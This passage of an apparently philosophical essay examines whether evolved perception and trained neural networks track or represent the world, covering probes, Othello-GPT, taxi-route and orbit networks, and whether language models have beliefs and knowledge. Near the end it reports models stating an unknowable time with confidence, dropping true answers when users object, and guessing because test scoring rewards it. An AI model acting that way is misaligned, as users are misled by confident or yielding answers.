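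This is weaker than what Berke and colleagues mean by "veridical", because it requires an animal to distinguish states without requiring its percepts to reflect their order. Dalla Riva also describes an objection by the vision scientist Barton Anderson that gives a reason why order might matter. An animal has to keep many things, such as its body temperature, within limits. To decide whether to move into the sun or the shade, it needs a percept that shows whether it is too hot or too cold, not just that something is wrong.

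In a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues use a very small model to show why the amount of information an animal has is a poor guide to how well it will do. In the model, the world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to say whether the first digit is 0 or 1.

| How the percepts group the states | Information about the world | Best accuracy on the first digit |
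|---|---|---|
| 00 with 01; 10 with 11 | 1 bit | 100% |
| 00 with 10; 01 alone; 11 alone | 1.5 bits | 75% |
| 00 with 01; 10 alone; 11 alone | 1.5 bits | 100% |

The second grouping carries more information than the first, but it puts two states that need different answers in the same group. The third grouping keeps the first's distinction and adds one that is useless for this task. The added distinction does no harm, because the animal can give the same answer to 10 and 11. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked all 135 cases, across three tasks, in which one grouping adds distinctions to another. The finer grouping did better in 90 cases and equally well in the other 45.

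Extra distinctions can therefore never lower the best payoff an animal could get, as long as they require no extra resources and the animal uses them well. This also explains why the animal that could tell six states apart did better than Fitness-only. Accurate perception can still lose if it uses too much energy, if the animal has too few percepts to mark every difference, or if the animal responds badly to what it perceives. The first two are real pressures on animals and give Hoffman's view some support, but they are reasons to expect animals to perceive less of the world, not to perceive it in entirely the wrong terms.

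### Preserving order and knowing

Even when a "veridical" strategy wins, the organisms that use it needn't know anything. Berke and colleagues take their definition of "veridical" from Hoffman's group and deliberately set aside other notions of accuracy, including those based on reliability. On this definition, the kitchen thermometer with the slipped scale is perfectly veridical, because its readings still preserve order. It makes no difference which resources look red and which look green, and nothing in the model determines what either colour represents, so the percepts could be as false as a belief in witch-trees.

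An interface strategy, on the other hand, needn't involve any mistake. As Martínez points out, "truth" in this debate means truth about things that don't depend on the animal. Whether a pool suits a frog's eggs does depend on the frog, but it is still a fact. Suppose very salty and very fresh pools produce the same percept in the frog, and this percept represents them as unsuitable for eggs. The percept is then true of both, and a reliabilist who thinks frogs have beliefs could say that the frog knows the pools are unsuitable. The percept would be false only if it represented something else, such as a level of salt that the pools don't share.

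The same problem arises with one of Hoffman's favourite examples, an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with a kind of beer bottle that is brown and shiny like the females. Hoffman takes this to show that the beetle relies on a useful trick rather than on accurate perception. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, whose reply Martínez cites, suggests that the beetle may correctly perceive a shiny brown surface. This dispute, like the one over what the frog's eye represents, is about the content of perception, and measuring the beetle's reproductive success won't settle it.

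## What the internal states of trained networks track

Biologists can observe only part of what happens inside a jewel beetle, but researchers can record every internal state of an artificial neural network, change any of them, and see what the network does next. This lets them look for a world model, an internal structure that the system uses and that mirrors how the states of an environment relate and change.

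Not everyone uses the term so strictly. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that it remains loosely defined, covering everything from models that predict how an environment will change to systems that generate observations and actions together. Some researchers also apply it to a representation of the present state alone. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a network represents the present state, whether it represents what leads to what, and whether it uses either.

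Some theorists have argued that we don't need to look, because any sufficiently successful system must contain a model.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps some outcome of a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that a brain must form models of its environment insofar as it is successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive. If that were right, it would count against the argument that survival requires only tracking.

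In their setup, the system produces an event, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is the measure of uncertainty applied earlier to the predator alarm, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. They then prove that the simplest optimal regulator gives one definite response to each event:

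1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes.
2. It could then use one response slightly more often and the other slightly less. One such change would make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, which would lower the entropy.
3. So the regulator was not optimal after all. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome.
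4. Dropping all but one of those responses changes no outcome and leaves a simpler regulator.

The regulator is a "model" only in the sense that the system's events map to the regulator's responses. That mapping can be trivial. If closing a valve produces the same outcome whatever the system does, the simplest optimal regulator always closes the valve, and its response carries no information about the system. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that such a permissive definition applies even to systems that don't use an internal model.

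The theorem also has little to do with being a *good* regulator, because its criterion is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how varied they are and not how desirable. A thermostat that kept a kitchen at exactly minus ten degrees would be optimal. Conant and Ashby point out that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, though needlessly complex.

John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains that the theorem's proof shows only that the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then chooses a response, not that it works out the state internally. He offers a different theorem, with conditions under which it would have to. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently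 no model. Their version of the theorem is about how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates something. This is a more modest claim than saying the agent contains a model, since an observer can interpret even a thermostat as having beliefs about the room.

If the mapping isn't trivial, the regulator's responses vary reliably with the system, but this is only tracking, which the survival argument already allows for.

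### Agents that adapt or reach many goals

More recent theorems assume much more about the agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one kind of decision in an environment of causally connected variables, such as a doctor who sorts patients by risk. They assume that:

- the decision doesn't affect the other variables on which the payoff depends;
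- the best decision depends on how probable the environment's various states are; and
- if any of the variables change, the agent knows what has changed and still decides almost as well as possible, without further training.

The changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, and randomly mixing such changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such environments, anyone who knew what the agent would do after each change could work out the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may omit weak causal links.

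The method looks for the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor does better to classify a ward's patients as high-risk if they received drug A and as low-risk if they received drug B, but we don't know how much better in either case. If the doctor switches to "high-risk" once the chance that they received drug A passes 25%, the advantage of the right classification must be three times as great with drug A as with drug B, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Enough such comparisons determine the causal model.

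Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. An action taken in one state leads to another state with some fixed probability P. The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, then determines an estimate of each P with an error of at most

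√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when the agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals and at most 0.03 when it can handle 501. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01 and δ is still 0.1, the error with 51 sub-goals could be as high as 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

The estimates come from either-or goals. As a rough illustration, we could tell a robot to push a door 100 times and make one of two predictions come true, either that the door opens at most 30 times or that it opens more often. The robot's first move must show which one it is aiming for. If we repeat this with numbers other than 30 until its choice changes, we learn roughly how often the door opens.

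Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

Neither theorem applies to an agent with one narrow task in unchanging surroundings. Richens and colleagues also prove that if we know only that an agent is optimal at goals it must reach with its next action, we can't extract anything useful about the probabilities from it, since the same policy could be optimal whatever the probabilities were. Similarly, a frog that only has to snap at passing flies may have a world model, but its success gives us no reason to think so. Changing surroundings can also make a causal model necessary, as they do for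 Richens and Everitt's agent, which has just one kind of payoff. But the frog doesn't adapt to change either, since it starves if its food stops moving.

For agents that meet the conditions, the theorems go further than Berke's result that perception serving many goals tends to preserve order, because they cover what leads to what. But they don't show that the agent represents any of this to itself. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They are right to be cautious, because an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history would also pass their test. We could extract the probabilities from the table, just as a forester extracts a tree's age from its rings.

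Requiring an agent to do well at every goal is also demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that general agents don't perform equally well at all tasks, and seeks guarantees about one transition at a time by considering only goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. An agent might then, for example, have an accurate model of how doors behave and a poor one of stairs.

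### Reading a network's activity

To find out what a particular network represents, researchers usually start with a probe, a small classifier or formula that they train to read a property off the network's internal activity. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave a well-known example in 2023. They fed place names to Llama 2 language models and recorded the activity in each layer as a long list of numbers, a₁, a₂ and so on. They then looked for weights that would make a simple sum match each place's position:

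latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

The formula, with weights chosen using some of the place names, recovered the rough locations of the others when tested on them. Similar probes recovered dates from the names of historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

The probe result is good evidence that the network's activity tracks where places are. The network's state after reading "Vienna" differs systematically from its state after reading "Vancouver", in a way that reflects the cities' locations. The result is weaker evidence that the network represents geography. Nearby places often appear in the same texts, so the activity may be tracking which names occur together, with location as a by-product. A list of positions also isn't a model of how anything changes, and the network may never use the information the probe finds.

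A high score may not even reveal much about the network, because the probe itself learns part of the task. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising the labels. If it does almost as well on random labels as on real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

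Another check is to probe an untrained network, whose activity already varies with its input. In a 2026 study of a network trained on taxi routes, described below, a linear formula predicted the latitude and longitude of street intersections almost perfectly, with an R² (the proportion of the variation that a formula accounts for) of 0.988. The same method applied to an untrained network still gave an R² of about 0.53.

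Even when a probe passes both checks, we can't tell from it which of several readable properties the network relies on, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* To settle that, researchers can alter the network's activity so that the probe reads a different state, and see whether the network behaves as if it were in that state. They should also make random changes of similar size for comparison, since almost any large disturbance will change what a network does.

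Richens and colleagues worry that this is circular, because expecting a network to adapt sensibly to such changes amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. This seems too harsh, because an experimenter doesn't have to assume that the network will adapt, and it might produce nonsense instead.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has combined these ideas into three tests for whether a network's activity represents a property:

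1. *Information:* the activity carries information about the property.
2. *Use:* the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation:* the activity can be wrong about the property.

A probe with suitable controls can provide evidence on the first test, and an intervention can provide evidence on the second. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes mainly support the first. The third test, which excludes tree rings, is the closest to the theories of content discussed earlier. An intervention can help with this test too. If an experimenter makes a network act as though the state were different from the real one, and the network performs worse in just the way we would expect, it is natural to say that the altered activity misrepresents the real state.

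### A network that plays Othello

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board and turning over some of their opponent's tiles. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. Each move was written only as the name of a square, and they gave the network no board or rules.

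Probes could still read the state of the board from the network's activity. Li and colleagues then changed the activity to correspond to a different board, and the network's predictions changed to match. According to Richens and Everitt, this worked even for boards unlike any in its training. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a simpler encoding (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). The network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" rather than "black", "white" or "empty", and researchers can control its predictions by adding and subtracting patterns of activity.

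These experiments are good evidence that Othello-GPT passes all three of Harding's tests. Its activity tracks the board, the network uses this activity to predict moves, and after an intervention the activity misrepresents the board that the moves produced. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven achieved up to 99% accuracy in what Yuan and Søgaard call "unsupervised grounding", and they learned very similar features of the board.

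How much a network learns depends on which games it sees. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on artificial games and the other on championship games. A network that tracks the board should allow the same moves after any two openings that lead to the same board. The first version usually did, but the second usually didn't. When the experimenters forced unexpected moves, the first continued to play almost perfectly, while the second failed immediately. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games show only a small part of what the rules allow.

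In their 2025 paper, Vafa and his colleagues asked instead whether networks that have learned Othello use the board when they learn something new. They created tasks in which each board has a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should predict the same label for two games that lead to the same board, and often different labels when the boards differ.

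A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on the board game Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, where 1 is perfect, while a transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. This second score was lower after training on Othello for all five kinds of network tested.

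The networks seemed to be grouping boards by which moves were legal. When the experimenters trained them to draw the board, the networks often drew a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves. The legal moves are a proxy for the board, in the sense used throughout, since many boards share the same ones. The two sets of findings may still be compatible, because a network can use the board to predict moves and yet, when learning a new task from a few examples, rely first on the features that mattered most in its original training.

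### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In their 2024 study, Vafa and his colleagues also trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north" or "southwest", and the network had to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes between the ends of real taxi rides, another from routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower than usual, and a third from random walks.

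All three networks gave directions that followed real streets at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. But a network can predict legal moves well without tracking anything. Vafa and his colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

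They therefore devised a harder test, which checked whether the network allowed the same continuations for two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, as it should. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn. The table shows how often a probe correctly identified the taxi's location, the score for treating equivalent routes alike (1 is perfect), and the share of routes that stayed on real streets at different detour rates.

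| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Equivalent routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with slower streets | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first two networks broke down after very few detours, although the probe scores suggested that their internal states tracked their location. Even the random-walk network seemed to have a poor map. When Vafa and his colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that none of the networks came close to recovering the real map.

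Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a very different conclusion. They averaged the activity at each intersection to get a typical pattern, then identified the taxi's position by finding the pattern closest to the network's current activity. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. The activity also reflected how the streets connect. Given the activity and a legal turn, a probe could identify the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

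To test whether the network used these patterns, Beckmann and colleagues picked pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted its pattern from the network's activity and added the other's. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the move that would have been right at the other intersection. It never chose that move without the swap, and chose it only 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections.

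The network also has a "goal compass", a pattern that indicates the direction of the destination. With this pattern removed, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. So the network has a map, tracks its place on it, and has a way of choosing where to go next. This is one of the clearest examples of a network using a world model, though the world it models is very simple.

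The network still sometimes drives along streets that don't exist, which Beckmann and colleagues attribute to how tightly it packs the map. More than 4,500 patterns have to fit into lists of 1,600 numbers, so they overlap. The network's signal for its position weakens when it has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in training. The pattern for a different intersection may then become the strongest, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. When the experimenters strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of long test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%.

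These mistakes are the best evidence that the network passes Harding's third test, because they occur without anyone tampering with its activity. The taxi is at one intersection, but the network's activity represents another, and the network acts as if the taxi were there.

The patterns also combine features of the strategies that compete in Hoffman's models. Almost every intersection has a distinguishable pattern, but intersections that allow the same turns have similar ones, and confusing these does no immediate harm. During training, a smaller network learned which turns were legal before it could reliably distinguish the intersections, so it seems to have started with a useful proxy and learned the map later.

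When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same method to the other two taxi networks, they could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections. These figures count the intersections that the method gets right at least nine times in ten. They are compatible with the earlier probe scores of 91% and 92%, which were averages over test routes, because a probe can do well on average by being right about the busiest places. Both networks had a working compass, so they may be relying on the direction of the destination and on habits that suit ordinary routes. That would explain why even a few detours make them fail.

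Beckmann's findings also make purely behavioural tests harder to interpret. In 146 pairs of equivalent routes, the random-walk network identified the shared intersection correctly every time, yet it failed the test of equivalent continuations on 94 of them. Vafa and his colleagues had given a similar test to large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the whole arrangement but scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. Vafa and his colleagues concluded that it had no coherent model of the puzzle, but it may have had one and used it badly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models. However, a 2026 paper by Michael Lepori and others, cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that language models can still form representations from a prompt and then fail to use them.

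### Orbits without gravity

In their 2025 paper, Vafa and his colleagues also simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

The planets in the simulation moved according to Newton's laws, on which the force between a planet and its sun is

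F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like this, the experimenters trained it further to predict the forces in our own solar system, and gave it 1% of the true values as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted its answers. It found a different law for each of five samples, and all five were wrong. One made the force depend only on one of the masses, as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simpler method that had direct access to the masses, relative positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

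The network therefore tracks where the planets will be, but its answers about force follow no single law. Vafa and his colleagues compare it to Johannes Kepler, who worked out that planets move in ellipses before Newton explained why. Their simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet keeps to its ellipse, and a geometric rule is enough to predict its position. The network's original task did not reward it for representing forces.

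*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why the network failed, describes the result as showing that gravitational forces don't emerge in the network's internal representations. The experiments support the slightly weaker conclusion that the network doesn't readily apply Newton's law when it learns a new task. Vafa and his colleagues deliberately studied how the network learns instead of searching its existing activity for forces. A careful probe might still find forces there, though an intervention would be needed to show that the network used them. The design of a network clearly matters too. Vafa and his colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

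Failing to learn Newton's law doesn't make the network's predictions less reliable. Kepler knew where Mars would be without knowing what kept it in orbit, so a reliabilist has no reason to say that knowing a planet's position requires knowing Newton's law. If the network doesn't know the planet's position, there must be another reason, such as that it has no beliefs.

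## Whether a language model knows what it reliably gets right

Unlike the orbit network, which produces a position, a language model produces sentences that would express beliefs if a person wrote them. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney, and the model answers "Canberra". To know this, the model must have states that are about Australia, it must believe that Canberra is the capital, and that belief must be linked to the truth or backed by a grasp of reasons in whatever way the right theory of knowledge requires. The model may meet some of these conditions and not others.

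### About the world or about text

Language models learn mostly from text, so their states might track only text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. As Reynolds summarises their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages, and tries to impersonate one of the two. It can't observe either island, so Bender and Koller hold that its replies are disconnected from what the two people are discussing.

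That seems too strong. If the people write about rain more often when it rains, their messages carry information about the weather, and so do any states of the octopus that vary with those messages. But tree rings carry information about the weather too, so this doesn't show that the octopus has thoughts about rain.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model's internal states can be about the world whether or not anyone interprets them. They think this requires only referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it refers to. On their account, which draws on teleosemantics, the states must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it.

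Training could provide such a history. Suppose one of the model's states varies with which city is a country's capital, and training strengthened it because it helped predict the next word. The state might then have the function of indicating capitals. But it also varied with which city people *call* the capital, and the training score depended directly on people's words. It is therefore unclear which of the two the state has the function of indicating, just as it is unclear whether the frog's state has the function of indicating food or small dark moving things.

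Later training can strengthen a model's connection with the world. If a rater checks an atlas before marking "Sydney" wrong as the capital of Australia, the reward depends on which city is the capital. Reynolds warns that raters may instead reward confidence or agreement, and a model can then track their approval very well while its answers become less accurate.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that every account of grounding only adds another description, whereas real grounding would not be a linguistic relation. But an account of grounding can be correct without grounding anything itself, just as a description of digestion can be correct without digesting anything.

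Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a different conclusion by treating language models like maps and scientific models. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels is misusing it, because it is still a map of Lisbon. Ruyant therefore thinks that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents. He gives three reasons for thinking that language models represent something linguistic:

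- They process text in pieces called tokens, which may be fragments of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these don't stand for parts of anything in the world.
- Developers train them on texts, but would have used data about the world if they had wanted a model of the world.
- Their makers call them models of language.

He concludes that a model represents the kind of language that counts as appropriate, which its makers define by choosing texts and rewarding certain replies. When it completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output represents an English word and not a kind of astronomical object. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of make-believe, although the chatbot's text becomes real when someone sends it as an email.

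Ruyant admits that his reasons are debatable, and none seems decisive. Single letters don't stand for parts of the world either, but people use them to write about Venus. Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves but still came to use a representation of the board. Names are weak evidence, since "atom" comes from a word for something that can't be cut, and atoms can be split. Ruyant also asks what a whole model represents for the people who use it, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what its internal states represent, so both could be right. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, similarly separates representation that depends on inference from representation that tracks the environment, and argues that people conflate different dimensions of meaning in disputes about language models.

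An experiment could help settle what a particular state is about. Suppose a model is continuing a story in which a character believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. A state that indicates what is likely to appear in the text should change to match the character's mistake, while a state that indicates the real capital should stay the same even when the model writes "Sydney".

### Whether a model has beliefs

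A model might need both kinds of state to predict text well. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann considered the objection that a system trained only to predict words cannot have beliefs. They replied that tracking the truth might help with prediction, just as it might help an animal to reproduce. For example, if a story gives a train's departure time and the length of the journey, a model that works out the arrival time is more likely to predict the next sentence. This shows that training could favour states that track the truth, but not that it has. The argument also has the same gap as the survival argument, since tracking the truth is not the same as believing it.

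Levinstein and Herrmann also tested two early kinds of probe meant to show whether a model takes a statement to be true. Probes that worked on simple statements often failed on the same statements with "not" added. If a probe classifies both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as true, it isn't detecting belief and may instead be responding to how often the words occur together.

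Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. Roughly, they are:

- *Accuracy:* it is mostly right about things the model should be able to get right.
- *Coherence:* it fits together logically, so that it doesn't mark a statement and its negation as both true.
- *Uniformity:* it works in the same way across different subjects.
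- *Use:* the model relies on it in producing answers.

They draw on experiments that show the limits of using one of these criteria alone. For instance, a representation of what most people write would be accurate about most subjects but wrong where most people are mistaken.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, examine how well a belief holds up alongside a model's other beliefs. Fitelson is the philosopher who, with Sober, replied to Plantinga. Their method has four steps:

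1. A probe reads the model's activity for a statement and estimates the probabilities that it is true, false or neither. If "true" is the most probable, the statement counts as a belief. If "neither" is, the model counts as suspending judgement.
2. The lowest probability of "true" among these beliefs becomes the threshold for belief.
3. For each belief P and each other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve, a probe reads the activity for "Given x, P" and estimates the probability of P given x.
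4. The stability of P is the share of these other statements for which that probability stays above the threshold.

Suppose there are 100 other statements that a model doesn't disbelieve, and "Oslo is in Norway" stays above the threshold given 88 of them. Its stability is then 0.88. The other 12 might include "Oslo is in Sweden", if the model doesn't already disbelieve it.

Dies and colleagues tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of treatments. The probability of a belief typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. When two sets of beliefs were equally probable, the less stable set shifted more under repeated challenges from a user in 83% of the combinations of model and subject.

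This is better evidence of belief than a probe's accuracy alone, because it also concerns coherence and has some connection with behaviour. The probabilities needed only small adjustments to become coherent. But a correlation with behaviour doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads, and the study is only a limited test of uniformity because the threshold differs for each subject. Oddly, coherence in Dies and colleagues' sense also requires that "Given x, P" never be more probable than P alone, so no statement can make another more credible. They chose this scale deliberately, and also report a second estimate that avoids it.

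Another difficulty is that researchers train these probes on statements labelled true or false. If a probe classifies a false statement as true, the model may have a false belief or the probe may have made a mistake. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that such methods are too fragile, and that interpretation should be based on what models do.

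Whether a language model believes something depends as much on the standard for belief as on the evidence. A model could easily have a belief in the thin sense that Rose and Schaffer applied to Kate in her exam, which requires only that the information is stored and available. On a richer view, believing that Canberra is Australia's capital also means tending to reason and act accordingly, so a model that switches to "Sydney" as soon as a user objects would hardly qualify. But perhaps the objection only masks the belief, as panic did for Kate. The comparison would be stronger if the model's internal representation of the capital stayed the same while its answer changed.

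### One answer and three processes

Suppose the model does believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A reliabilist then faces the generality problem, because there are at least three ways to describe the process that produced the belief. The figures below are invented.

| Description of the process | Share of answers that are true |
|---|---|
| Answering factual questions from what it learned in training | 60% |
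| Naming the capitals of countries from what it learned in training | 99% |
| Answering "Canberra" when someone asks for Australia's capital | 100% |

The broadest description groups Canberra with the birthdays of obscure people. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a statistical reason for expecting a model to do much worse on such birthdays than on capitals. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to learn each one separately. Their analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from its initial training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capitals are different because thousands of texts repeat them.

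The narrowest description has the same fault as the rule about the tea leaves. As long as Canberra is the capital, the answer "Canberra" can't be wrong, even if the model learned it from a made-up list.

The middle description seems right, but a reliabilist needs a reason for choosing it. Reynolds suggests describing a system by the routes through which information reaches and corrects its answers, and settling on that description before seeing how well the system performs. If we describe a system with a search tool only as "answering medical questions reliably", we may expect it to do just as well when a question requires measuring something about the patient. "Answering from medical records" would give us a more accurate expectation. Reynolds accepts that the proposal fails if such descriptions don't improve predictions about new cases.

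This is an improvement, but the route alone doesn't distinguish the answer "Canberra" from an answer about an obscure birthday, since both come from training text. We would have to add that the text about capitals is plentiful and stable, which Reynolds also thinks matters. Researchers may eventually be able to apply Lyons's proposal too, by identifying the algorithm that produced an answer. That should be easier with a network than with a person, because researchers can record and change a network's internal activity.

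### If the fact changes after training

Suppose Australia moves its capital to Melbourne a month after a model's training ends. Without a search tool or an update, the model will keep answering "Canberra". It won't know the capital after the move, but the possibility of such a move might also undermine its knowledge while Canberra is still the capital.

On Nozick's theory, whether the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia depends partly on what it would believe if Canberra weren't the capital. If Australians had originally chosen another city, the training text would have named that city, and so would the model. But if the capital had moved last month, the model would still believe it was Canberra. The recent move seems closer to the actual situation because it leaves nearly all of history unchanged, so the model's belief is probably not sensitive. But the same is true of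 a scientist who has spent the winter in Antarctica without any news, and surely she still knows the capital, so the result is questionable.

The safety condition gives a more plausible result. Capitals rarely change, so the model's belief could not easily have been false. Its belief about who is prime minister, formed by the same method, is less safe, and becomes even less so as time passes after training. For some questions, the model's answer is never safe. *The Polite Liar* reports that in October 2024 a commercial model told a user that it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo, then withdrew the answer when the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time. Even if the time had been right, the model would have been no better placed to know it than someone looking at Russell's stopped clock.

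A model may also fail Nozick's fourth condition, because it might easily give up a true answer. Studies cited by Dies and colleagues found that models' factual judgements can change when someone rewords a question or disagrees. A model that would give up "Canberra" after one mistaken objection fails the condition, as does the man who happened to miss the false denials of the dictator's death.

### What a model can tell about its own answers

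Reflective knowledge requires a model to have a view of its own reliability. The most direct evidence of such a view is calibration, the match between the model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that gives 50 answers with 70% confidence should get about 35 right.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked two OpenAI models to state their confidence when given different kinds of evidence. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, the newer model.

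| What the model had to go on | Science questions: confidence | Science questions: correct | Arithmetic problems: confidence | Arithmetic problems: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 93% | 73% | 92% | 24% |
| Good evidence | 99% | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| A guess or bad reasoning with the right answer | 90% | 88% | 83% | 54% |
| Conflicting evidence | 88% | 68% | 88% | 17% |

GPT-4o was far too confident about arithmetic when it had no evidence. It also used poorly supported answers. On science questions, an explanation based on something like a lucky guess helped it answer more questions correctly but hardly changed its confidence. In a separate test, evidence from more authoritative sources raised confidence but didn't always lead to more correct answers. These tests used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so we can infer little from them about current models, but they do show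 that a model can respond to the quality of its evidence in some ways and not in others.

Good calibration wouldn't be enough for reflective knowledge either. A thermometer with a printed margin of error may be perfectly calibrated without having any view about itself. Calibration may also make no difference to what a model writes. As *The Polite Liar* points out, a model might be 60% confident that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712, yet state it without qualification.

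Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests encourage models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake or "I don't know" earns nothing, a model will score higher by always guessing. If a mistake instead lost three points, an answer with probability p of being right would score p − 3(1 − p) on average, so answering would score better than "I don't know" only if p was above 75%. A confident false answer may therefore be a product of the scoring, like the predator alarm's many false alarms, and doesn't prove that the model has no information about its own uncertainty.

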